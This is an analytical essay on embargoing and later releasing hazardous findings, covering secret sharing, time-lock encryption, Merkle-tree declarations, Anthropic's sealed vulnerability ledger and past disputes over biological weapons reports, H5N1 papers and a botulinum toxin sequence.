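The 1996 paper argued that the opening time could be controlled reasonably well because consumers could buy hardware almost as fast as an intelligence agency's. In 2019, the specialized chips were about twenty times as fast as Fabrot's computer. If a company sealed a biological file this way, the first person to read it would be whoever had the best hardware and started early, and that person would not have to tell anyone.

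The company could instead divide the key among trustees, using a method Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each trustee receives a different point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and read off the key. One trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve instead of a line allows the company to require more than two trustees to recover the key.

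Choosing how many trustees must cooperate involves a trade-off. Suppose each of five trustees has a 10% chance of being unavailable on the release date and a 10% chance of giving away a share beforehand, all independently.

| Trustees needed to rebuild the key | Chance that the file can be opened too early | Chance that nobody can open it on time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
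| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

The real risks are probably higher. Trustees in one country could all receive the same court order, and over 25 years some will die or lose their files. But trustees can check whether a vaccine exists before they open a file, whereas a puzzle becomes solvable either way.

### Time-lock services

Newer services combine trustees with a public clock. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organizations, runs software called drand, and each member holds a share of a secret key. Every few seconds on its current network, enough members sign the number of the current time slot and publish the signature.

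*tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) uses that signature as a decryption key. Someone can lock a file today to the number of a time slot in 2031 without telling the League. Once the League signs that number, anyone with a copy can open the file, even if the person who locked it objects. Gailly and colleagues suggest embargoed documents as one use. The company would have to distribute copies at the start, because it could still delete a file that existed only on its own server.

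Users have to trust the League not to open files early and to still be running when the files are due to open. When Gailly and colleagues wrote, the League had 23 nodes and any 13 could produce a signature, so 13 dishonest nodes could have secretly computed all future signatures. drand's *Timelock Encryption* also warns that a quantum computer could break the encryption, and that members would delete their keys if the League shut down, which would leave the remaining files sealed.

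The League has already shut down one of its networks, fastnet, which it launched in March 2023 and which people could use for time-locking. Within months, outside programmers noticed that fastnet's signatures did not comply with a technical standard. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, announced that the network would stop that December and that nobody would be able to decrypt files due to open after the shutdown. The League could not contact the files' owners because it does not know who its users are. drand later gave users until October 31, 2024, to move to the replacement network.

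A more serious flaw appeared in June 2024, when a software update let one rogue member recover the whole secret key. The flaw got through even though reviewers had read every line of the new code and auditors had checked the changes to the cryptography. The League fixed it in February 2025 after a member reported it. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, is confident that nobody exploited it on any major network, since other members would have noticed immediately. The service looks adequate for an embargo of a few months. It would be reckless to rely on it for 25 years, because Karma's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a list of grant-funded work, describes the League's upkeep only through the end of 2026.

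### An escrow for nuclear declarations

The closest design to a sealed weapons assessment comes from nuclear diplomacy. American plans for disarming North Korea have begun with a full declaration of its nuclear sites and weapons. North Korea would see this as handing its enemy a list of targets while negotiations could still collapse. Philippe and colleagues propose that North Korea commit to a complete declaration at the start and then reveal it one site at a time.

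The scheme uses a Merkle tree, the same pairing of hashes that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta used to date documents. With four sites, North Korea would hash each site's record, then hash the first two hashes together and the last two together. It would hash those two results into a single value, the root, and publish only that. To open site 4, it would reveal that site's record, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. Inspectors could then recompute the root and confirm that site 4 was in the original declaration, without learning anything about the other three.

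The full design covers North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. Every point has its own place in the tree, although Philippe and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 sites. For an empty point, North Korea commits to a statement that nothing is there. If American satellites later photograph a suspicious building, the United States can name the grid point, and North Korea must show whether it declared a site there. If it did not, inspectors visit.

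Each record contains its own nonce. Without one, the United States could hash "nothing here" for every grid point and use the points that didn't match as a target list. The record also contains a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. The record can include a second sealed layer, containing for instance the number of warheads, which North Korea opens shortly before an inspection.

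Inspectors still have to visit sites to check whether the declaration is true, and what they learn depends on who chooses the sites. If 15 of 150 declared sites were false, inspectors who picked 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one false site. If North Korea picked, it could show them 20 genuine sites, and they would learn little about the rest. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might well prefer to choose, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive.

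Others have since proposed similar schemes. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose tracking warheads with a sealed "Warhead Passport". UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that even without a treaty, a country could use sealed declarations and satellite images to show that some of its missile silos are empty.

An agency could build the same kind of tree from a risk assessment, with a separate place for each paragraph. If it sealed the document as a single file, blacking out one word would change the hash, and nobody could check the redacted version against the original seal. With a tree, it could open the paragraph that gives the probability, keep the technical annex closed, and still prove that the original contained both. The agency could also borrow from the grid by answering a fixed list of questions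 in every assessment and sealing "not studied" where it had no answer. Critics could then ask about a particular question and learn whether the assessors had studied it.

### False, vague and unopened findings

Even a perfect seal proves only that a particular file existed by a particular date. A team can seal a false or mistaken finding, or leave out a test that went badly. A vague memo will still be hard to score when it is opened three years later. Rivest and colleagues warn that a time-locked message "could be junk", and readers would normally discover this only when it opened. A register makes a company's refusal to open a file visible, which may embarrass the company, but critics still can't read the file.

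A time lock prevents the company from refusing to release the finding, but this makes it dangerous for biological detail. Suppose that in 2026 the company time-locks a full evaluation, including the laboratory steps its model helped with most, until 2031 because it expects a vaccine by then. If the vaccine fails, or cheaper equipment lets more people do the work, neither the company nor a government can recall the copies. Officials could ask the League's members not to sign that time slot, but this would also block every other file due at the same moment.

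Publishing the encrypted file is risky even before its release date, because it contains the full evaluation. Anyone can save a copy and decrypt it early if the key leaks or a quantum computer breaks the encryption. A hash is much safer to publish because 256 bits are far too few to hold a laboratory protocol. Even someone who completely broke the hash function could at most confirm a guess about the text.

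The company could therefore time-lock its probability, its definitions and whatever reasons it can safely give, and publish only a hash of the hazardous annex. Trustees would hold the annex and release it only if they judged it had become safe. In the meantime, the company could show the annex to an independent expert, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and the expert could check that its hash matched the one in the register.

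## What happened when an AI developer sealed hazardous findings and promised to open them?

On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it kept from the public because the model was so skilled at attacking software. The company claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of the withheld files and promised to release the files within months. Software is a good test of such a promise because programmers can often establish within weeks whether a flaw is real.

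### The April promise

In a technical post that day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded that readers would find some of their claims difficult to verify. They printed 15 hashes, one for each of seven written reports and eight demonstrations of attacks. They promised to replace each hash with a link to its file no later than "90 plus 45 days" after the company reported the flaw to those responsible for the software.

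Both numbers come from a software industry convention, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains. Researchers who find a flaw keep it private for 90 days while the program's maintainers write a patch, or corrected version of the code. If the patch comes within that time, the researchers publish about 45 days after it, to give users time to install it. A flaw patched on day 90 can therefore stay secret for about 135 days.

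Carlini and colleagues warned that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, which "could be empty". The company had also chosen these 15 files itself. Opening them all would show that the company had found those flaws, but readers would still have to take its word for the thousands of others.

In the post, Carlini and colleagues justified using hashes by citing their pre-image resistance, which keeps attackers from reading the findings. They added that "for similar reasons" the company could not later reveal a different file with the same hash, but that depends on collision resistance. They were right in practice, because finding two files with the same 224-bit hash by brute force would take about $2^{112}$ attempts.

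The post did not say when Anthropic reported each flaw, so readers could not work out when each file was due. For flaws reported by April 7, the 135 days ended by August 20. On July 17, all 15 hashes were still in the post and none had become a link. Anthropic was probably still keeping its promise, because only files on flaws reported before March 4 would have been overdue. However, one file concerned a cryptography library flaw that had become public on the morning of the post. If the usual 45-day wait began then, Anthropic could have opened that file on May 22.

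### How the ledger works

On May 22, Anthropic launched a public dashboard with a ledger of sealed findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of a structured record of one finding. The record names the software project and contains a technical description, steps for reproducing the flaw, severity ratings and a hash of any demonstration. Anthropic does not list a nonce. This is probably safe because nobody could guess the wording of a technical report, though a record whose text fields were still empty would be easier to guess.

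Readers learn more about a finding as it moves through the process.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually the sealed record |

At the last stage, anyone can download the record and check it against the ledger. But nobody can use the ledger to check the April promise, because the April hashes came from a different version of the hash function and from differently written files. By November the ledger included opened entries for certificate flaws in two cryptography libraries, wolfSSL and Botan. One of these flaws may be the one that became public on April 7, but only the original April file could prove it.

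Anthropic's rule is never to remove a hash. If it retracts a finding, or edits one and seals the new version, it marks the old entry as withdrawn. If two entries describe the same flaw, it marks one as a duplicate. This makes it harder to seal many guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones. But an entry withdrawn before Anthropic opens it shows only its hash and date, so readers can't tell a false alarm from a corrected typo. Anthropic can also withhold a report again after publishing it, leaving the hash and identifiers in place.

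In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message sent to a security mailing list the day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean reported to the maintainers, not made public. He also noted that the ledger then had 1,611 entries. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2, and Anthropic (2026) gives most of those for the launch.

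| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| Findings disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Findings patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the findings they had received by November. Three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of findings disclosed, were lower than in October because Anthropic had found that many reports were duplicates. It explained this on the site and marked the duplicates in the ledger, which is how a public register should handle such a correction.

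### An outside check

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. On June 9, he reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch. Ten findings were past the 90-day mark and still sealed, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, and it left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that the April post had openly described.

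Garrity also complained that the deadlines were ambiguous. Anthropic promised in its policy to release details after 90 days or once a patch came out, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere in the policy it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer released a patch on day 20, details would be due on day 20 under the first rule and day 65 under the second. The two rules can be reconciled if Anthropic meant to publish a short warning first and the full report later, but the policy also allowed 14-day extensions and later dates in "extenuating circumstances". Outsiders who saw an old finding therefore couldn't tell whether its disclosure was overdue.

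Three months later, Garrity (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the first update had not come until late August. If so, the ten findings had stayed closed on the ledger for more than 160 days, longer than even the 90-plus-45-day limit allows. Anthropic may have withdrawn some of them or given their maintainers more time. Maintainers may have disclosed the details of others in their own announcements.

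After the August update, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings, 245 withdrawn ones and two duplicates. He thought so many withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings reviewed were real flaws. That inference is weak because most of the remaining findings were still waiting for a patch, and merely editing a report produces a withdrawal. But Anthropic had not published enough about the withdrawn entries to settle the question. Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 patches, more than twice as many as the ledger.

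The ledger's dates are another weakness. At launch, Anthropic wrote that the ledger would let people prove a finding's "commitment date". By November, it had dropped that claim and warned that the dates came from its own records and could be earlier than the day it computed the hash. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) dates one commitment to March 26, eight weeks before the ledger existed. It also gives June 2 as the day Anthropic revealed the flaw, although Garrity saw no update between the launch and June 9.

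An early date could matter if two companies claim to have found the same flaw. Garrity mentions that the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the OpenSSL cryptography library well before Anthropic reported it. He also counted 18 opened findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. In such a dispute, outsiders could rely only on the date the hash first appeared in public, preferably in a copy saved by someone else.

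Garrity's articles contain one such trace. In June he cited a flaw in Ghost, a publishing program, under one finding number. By November, Anthropic's dashboard linked the same security advisory to a different number. The company may have edited and resealed the report, or decided that the first entry was a duplicate. Its rules allow either. If it resealed the report, the new hash alone could not show what the original report contained.

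By November 2, Anthropic had made real progress in opening its findings. The dashboard now included the FreeBSD flaw missing in June and listed 95 of the 230 numbers assigned to Anthropic's findings in CVE, a public catalog of software flaws. Anthropic said the other numbers belonged to findings whose disclosure window had not ended or to catalog entries that were not yet public.

Anthropic also decides when the deadline period begins, because it runs from the day Anthropic reports a flaw. In May, no deadline applied to 827 confirmed flaws that it had rated high or critical but not yet reported. Anthropic blamed the delay on a shortage of people to review findings and write reports, which is believable given the numbers.

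Anthropic has shortened the disclosure deadlines for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets them at 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a 30-day wait after a patch. Reports sent before that date stay under the 90-day rule, so earlier promises still hold. The new policy keeps the "whichever comes first" wording and the exceptions. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium.

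### Comparing severity ratings

Claude rates each flaw as low, medium, high or critical. The sealed record fixes that rating, so Anthropic can't open a finding and claim that Claude had rated it lower. The record also contains the outside security firm's rating if Anthropic had it when it computed the hash. In that case, the hash doesn't prove that Claude rated the flaw before the firm did. If the firm later changes its rating, the published page shows both the old rating and the new one.

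In November, Anthropic published a comparison of Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Number of findings | Firm gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |
| All | 1,868 | 1,643 (88%) |

Almost 98% of the ratings were within one level of each other. This closely matches the April post, in which Carlini and colleagues reported exact agreement on 89% of 198 findings. When the firms disagreed with a "critical" rating, they usually lowered it to "high".

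The overall figure probably makes Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they are. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had examined 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws, but rated only 1,094 (62% of the total) high or critical and the other 493 medium or low. The November comparison contains only 57 such downgrades, so most of the 493 must be missing from it, probably because it covers only findings on the ledger and Anthropic gives priority to reporting the most serious flaws. The May figures are therefore a better guide to how far to trust a new "high" or "critical" rating from Claude.

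The comparison also excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers without an outside firm's review. These were 63% of all the findings it had reported.

Maintainers disagreed with Claude much more often than the firms did. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings that both it and a maintainer had assessed as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl*, for example, Claude and the outside firm both rated a flaw high and the maintainer rated it low. Maintainers know how people use their software, and some apply special rules that Claude did not have. They may also have a reason to play down flaws in their own work, so their ratings aren't a perfect standard either.

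Critics can at least test whether a finding is a real flaw, which is a more definite question than how severe it is. By November, the firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, though Anthropic hired them, and the total includes flaws that were already known or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Garrity contrasts this kind of figure with the experience of Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, who received five findings, only one of which was a confirmed security flaw. One project is very little evidence against thousands of reviews, but Stenberg, unlike the firms, was not working for Anthropic.

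### What a patch changes

Anthropic can promise to open its files within months because a patch removes most of the danger. Some danger remains because many users are slow to install patches, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw in the old version. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that maintainers have already patched. But the risk shrinks as people update their software. In its report on the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The rate for all flaws was about the same, though some attacks presumably go unnoticed.

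The deadline also pressures maintainers, who know that attackers may learn of the flaw if it isn't fixed within 90 days. If the maintainers still don't fix it, users who read the published warning can turn off the program or switch to another.

Many biological hazards cannot be patched as software can. Suppose an evaluation found that an AI model could help an amateur through a difficult step in producing a pathogen. The developer could add safeguards to its own model, but the method would still work. A vaccine might help, but it could take years to develop, and governments could not immediately vaccinate everyone who needed it. For some hazards, nobody could produce a fix at all, so a 90-day deadline would only give attackers a date to expect the method.

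## How long should an embargo last when the biological hazard outlives the decision?

If officials keep a biological assessment secret until its contents are safe to publish, they may release it too late for anyone to learn from it. An attacker can use a laboratory method for as long as it works, but critics can use the assessment to correct decisions only while people are still making similar decisions by similar methods, perhaps for a few years.

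### Two rates of decay

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone could measure on a single scale how much good a document's release would do by helping people correct decisions, and how much harm it would do by helping attackers. When the document is new, its learning value is 10 and its hazard is 12. Learning value halves every 2 years and hazard every 20, so after $t$ years they are

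$$L(t)=10\times 2^{-t/2}\quad\text{and}\quad H(t)=12\times 2^{-t/20}.$$

Release is justified only if its benefit, $L$, is larger than its harm, $H$. After 10 years, $L$ is about 0.3 and $H$ is about 8.5. Waiting reduces the harm, but it reduces the benefit much faster, so publishing the whole document is never justified.

Delaying disclosure of a software flaw can help. If the hazard started at 12 but halved every three months as users installed a patch, disclosure would start to do more good than harm after about four weeks and would be best after about eleven months. When a finding starts out more dangerous than useful, waiting helps only if the danger fades faster than the usefulness.

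Splitting the document changes how long the embargo should last. Suppose the verdict, the stated confidence and the reasoning account for 8 of the 10 points of learning value but only 1 of the 12 points of hazard, and a technical annex accounts for the rest.

| Years after writing | Whole document: learning | Whole document: hazard | Verdict and reasoning: learning | Verdict and reasoning: hazard |
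|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 11.2 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

The agency should publish the verdict and reasoning early, because publishing even these after about seven years would do slightly more harm than good. It should keep the annex secret. A 25-year rule for the whole document would release the reasoning far too late and the annex too early.

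Real assessments won't follow such smooth curves. Learning value can rise before it falls. For example, nobody could properly score the 1980 assessment of the Sverdlovsk outbreak until Meselson's team mapped the victims more than a decade later. Hazard can also rise, for instance if laboratory equipment gets cheaper. Prat's model also suggests an advantage in waiting until the facts are known, which publishing on the first day would give up. In the example, though, the reasoning still has four times as much learning value as hazard after a two-year delay.

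No one has a common scale for the two quantities, so the example can't set a date for any real document. Three disputes over biological findings show whether officials can split a document in practice and how well they judge the hazard.

### Weapons reports that officials took back

From 1943 to 1969, American government scientists wrote thousands of reports on developing and making biological weapons, and agencies later declassified hundreds of them. As Broad explained in *U.S. Selling Papers Showing How to Make Germ Weapons*, after 1969 there were fewer scientists who could judge what was safe to release, so officials increasingly relied on automatic declassification. In January 2002, months after letters containing anthrax had killed five people, a branch of the Commerce Department was still selling the reports to the public, including one from 1952 for $15.

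Raymond Zilinskas, who studied germ defenses at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, called much of this literature "really cookbook". Harry Dangerfield, a doctor who had worked at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons center, was reviewing 3,500 documents there. The review had begun as a search for more papers to declassify, but he now planned to recommend reclassifying more than 200.

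Late that month, officials began pulling reports from sale. Broad (2002) reported in *U.S. Tightening Rules on Keeping Scientific Secrets* that they had withdrawn 6,619 by mid-February, including modern reports that the government had never considered secret. The Pentagon planned to let panels of scientists decide which ones to restore, but the official responsible did not know when they would finish, so the embargo that replaced the release date had no set end.

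In March 2002, President Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to protect information that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction "regardless of its age". Under the guidance attached to his memo, *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002), agencies were to reclassify any such documents that they had declassified but never officially released. President Clinton's order, which was still in force, barred them from reclassifying anything they had officially released. Agencies could do little about reports the government had already sold except stop selling them and resist requests for copies.

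Critics of the withdrawals doubted that the reports were as dangerous as people feared. *Do Declassified Bioweapon Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002), in Steven Aftergood's newsletter Secrecy News, argued that making biological weapons takes practical skill that a report cannot convey, and that many of the techniques are common in medicine and industry. That is a reason to rate the initial hazard lower, though a report could still save a skilled person time. Steven Garfinkel, the recently retired head of the Information Security Oversight Office, warned that reclassifying public documents "could give visibility to information that would have been less noticed if left alone", and Broad's article had already printed several of the reports' titles.

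Others disagreed about how much good openness does. Robert Rich, who led a federation of biology societies, wanted papers on making weapons removed at once, but he thought the benefits of publishing basic research far outweighed the risks. Such research can lead to vaccines. The two-rate example leaves out that benefit because it counts only the correction of decisions.

The reports still alarmed specialists after 30 to 60 years, so a 20-year half-life may be too short for a working method. However, the withdrawals went well beyond methods. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a researcher later asked the National Archives for Fort Detrick's files from 1946 to 1956. The staff brought her 16 cartons in which withdrawal slips dated after 2002 had replaced every file. The files probably also contained budgets, letters and arguments about what the weapons could do, which historians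 could have used to check old threat assessments. Nobody had separated these from the methods beforehand, so removing everything was easiest in an emergency.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams wanted to publish their methods in *Science* and *Nature*.

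American officials asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel with no legal power to stop publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that authorized researchers would still receive those details. The proposal would therefore have made the conclusion public while letting qualified people check the work.

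The plan failed because nobody had a lawful way to carry it out. *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) reports that the board learned some months later that export controls, among other factors, meant the journals had to publish everything or nothing. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 for the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). The scientists had revised both papers, so the board was not judging quite the same text, but the lack of a middle option must have affected the result. The journals published both papers later that year.

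It's impossible to say which decision was right. Even if nobody has misused the papers in the fourteen years since 2012, that is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Fouchier had revealed that such a virus was possible when he announced his result at a conference in September 2011, before the board's decision, so the board could only have delayed the release of the method.

### The toxin that existing medicine could stop

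Two years later, scientists at the California Department of Public Health tried the approach that had failed for bird flu. Stephen Arnon's team reported that a strain of bacteria from a sick baby produced a new type of botulinum toxin, the first found in over 40 years, and that no available antitoxin could neutralize it. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, so the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them publish this warning in October 2013 without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to the health journalist Helen Branswell. Fouchier asked why the team had not waited until then to publish.

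Casadevall and colleagues, most of them journal editors, praised the arrangement but noted that it left open who counted as a responsible scientist, how those scientists would get the data, how the data would be preserved for later generations, and whether the withholding had a sunset provision.

NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been asking Arnon for the strain for more than two years. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, says that when he asked for the sequence, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel suspected that the toxin was only a hybrid of known types, but he could not check. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained in a letter to the journal that other laboratories could not evaluate the claim.

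| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The CDC first asks for the strain |
| May 2012 | Arnon meets federal officials, who also ask for it |
| October 2013 | The journal publishes the papers without the sequence |
| January 2014 | The CDC receives the strain |
| December 2014 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists publish the sequence |
| June 2015 | The CDC and the University of Wisconsin report that existing antitoxin works |

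The toxin did turn out to be a hybrid. The licensed antitoxin neutralized it completely in mice and cell cultures, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center that also reports news. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, guessed that Arnon's team had used an older, weaker military antitoxin. The FDA scientists had published the sequence six months before the antitoxin result because they already knew of the CDC's preliminary findings.

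The reason for secrecy was Arnon's risk assessment that no treatment existed. As long as he kept the strain and sequence to himself, nobody else could show that the assessment was wrong. Once the CDC had the strain, it got a preliminary answer in less than a year. If it had received the strain when it first asked, it might have found the mistake before the papers came out.

The release trigger was badly chosen too. If existing antitoxins could stop the toxin, nobody would need to develop a new one, so on a literal reading the sequence might have stayed secret forever. A better trigger would have been for a laboratory other than Arnon's to test whether any existing or new antitoxin worked.

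Responsibility for the secrecy was also unclear. California officials first said that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld, then admitted that this was untrue. A federal official wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that the government had made no such recommendation. It is hard to know who should end an embargo if nobody in particular decided to impose it.

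Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board and one of Casadevall's co-authors, still thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence. But he argued that Arnon's team could have shared the sequence with other laboratories under confidentiality agreements. To stop scientists from using secrecy against their competitors, he proposed that a third party without a conflict of interest hold such data, or that a sunset clause require its "ultimate release". Either would have been an improvement, but a ten-year sunset clause would have corrected the mistake much later than one cooperative laboratory did.

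### What a verdict can give away

The botulinum case also shows the danger of publishing only the conclusion. Readers learned of a natural toxin that supposedly had no treatment. If this had been true, attackers would have learned from the warning which toxin to look for.

A verdict can save an attacker time without describing any method. Suppose an attacker has ten possible approaches, only one of which works, and needs a year to try each. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 years on average. A published statement that identifies the right approach cuts this to one year. An AI developer could give away similar information by reporting which task its model helped with most. A list of approaches that don't work would also help an attacker.

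An assessor should therefore separate verdicts about the size of a risk from verdicts about its source. An attacker learns much less from "We put the chance of substantial uplift at 90%" than from a sentence naming the task, and critics can still score the estimate. In the two-rate example, a sentence that names the task belongs in the annex, even if it contains no laboratory detail. The drawback is that critics can't tell whether the assessor was right for the right reasons.

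Fragments are a harder problem, because each can be harmless alone and dangerous in combination. A reviewer who approves ten paragraphs one at a time makes ten decisions, but those paragraphs form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Across 100 assessments of that length there are almost 500,000 pairs, and some of the missing pieces may be in journals or in another agency's releases. Nobody can review all these combinations by hand. Heavier redaction reduces the risk, but an official worried about unknown combinations could use them to justify withholding anything.

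The objection that an attacker could assemble released fragments into a method is much stronger against releasing many detailed fragments than against releasing a few numbers. Twenty probabilities and their outcomes can show that a team is overconfident, and they contain almost nothing an attacker could use. Reviewers could also keep a record of everything an organization has released on a subject and compare each new fragment with it.

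Partial release can also weaken science if officials apply it too widely. In 2002 the White House suggested that microbiology journals omit the experimental details that other laboratories need to repeat a result. Ronald Atlas, the incoming president of the American Society for Microbiology, replied that this "takes apart the whole foundation of science". He was surely right about most papers. The argument for partial release applies only when the method is unusually dangerous, and even then someone outside the team has to be able to test it.

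### Choosing a release trigger

A fixed release date works better for an assessment's reasoning than for the dangerous methods it describes, because how long a method stays dangerous depends on future technology and medicine. Officials could require every biological assessment to release its verdict, its confidence level and any reasoning that is safe to publish after two or three years. The methods could stay in a secret annex. The American rule that declassifies records after 25 years has a weapons exemption that can protect such an annex, but the exemption does not release the reasoning any sooner.

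Waiting for a countermeasure could take decades. If a vaccine had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of still having none would be 60% after 10 years and 28% after 25. Even a vaccine might not justify release. Suppose that in the earlier example a vaccine removed nine-tenths of the hazard. Releasing the whole document would then do more good than harm only if the vaccine arrived within about seven years, because after that there would be too little left to learn from it. A vaccine that had reached few people would remove less of the hazard.

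Periodic renewal would probably suit the annex best, with whoever wants to keep the secret having to justify it each time. A truly dangerous method would rightly stay secret through decades of reviews. Reviews would help in cases like the botulinum toxin, where people were mistaken about the danger. After a year, a reviewer could have asked which antitoxins Arnon had tried and who had repeated his tests, and could have allowed further secrecy only if the strain was sent to the CDC. The reviewer has to be someone other than the holder and has to require new evidence. Otherwise renewal could become as automatic as it is for American patent secrecy orders.

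Staged access does not rely on a single trigger. Different readers see different parts at different times.

| Stage | Who sees it | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Everyone | Average accuracy over many forecasts | As the forecasts resolve |
| Cleared panel | Vetted outsiders | The whole document, including the annex | From the start |
| Public release | Everyone | Verdict, confidence and safe reasoning | After two or three years |
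| Annex | Everyone | Technical details | Only if a renewal review finds them safe |

Each stage can reveal errors that the others miss. Public scores would show whether a team is generally overconfident, but not that one laboratory had used a weak antitoxin. A panel could have found that error by sending the strain to a second laboratory. But a panel may share the assessors' assumptions, so the public still needs to see the reasoning. Panel review would probably help most with biological findings, because it can start while the decision is still open and doesn't publish the method.

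### Recent plans for staged access

Microsoft researchers and their partners used staged access when they published a study in *Science* in October 2025. The study showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order would not recognize them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers worked on the problem in confidence with those companies and biosecurity groups for ten months, and delayed publication until a fix was in wide use. Even then, they withheld the most sensitive data and code.

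The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, now holds this material in tiers sorted by hazard. Scientists who want it must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. The plan allows for declassification when the risks subside and for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work.

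This answers most of the questions that Casadevall and colleagues asked in 2013, including how to preserve the data. But the condition for declassification, "when risks subside," is vague because it has no date or test. The nondisclosure terms could also be a problem, because a scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted data must be able to tell the public that the conclusion is wrong, even if the proof has to stay secret. The case was easier than most biological ones because companies could update their screening software much as they would patch any other program.

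Other recent proposals would control biological data before AI developers can train models on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data from which an AI model could learn how to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural forms. The paper cites evidence that leaving viral data out of training made two biological AI models worse at tasks involving viruses.

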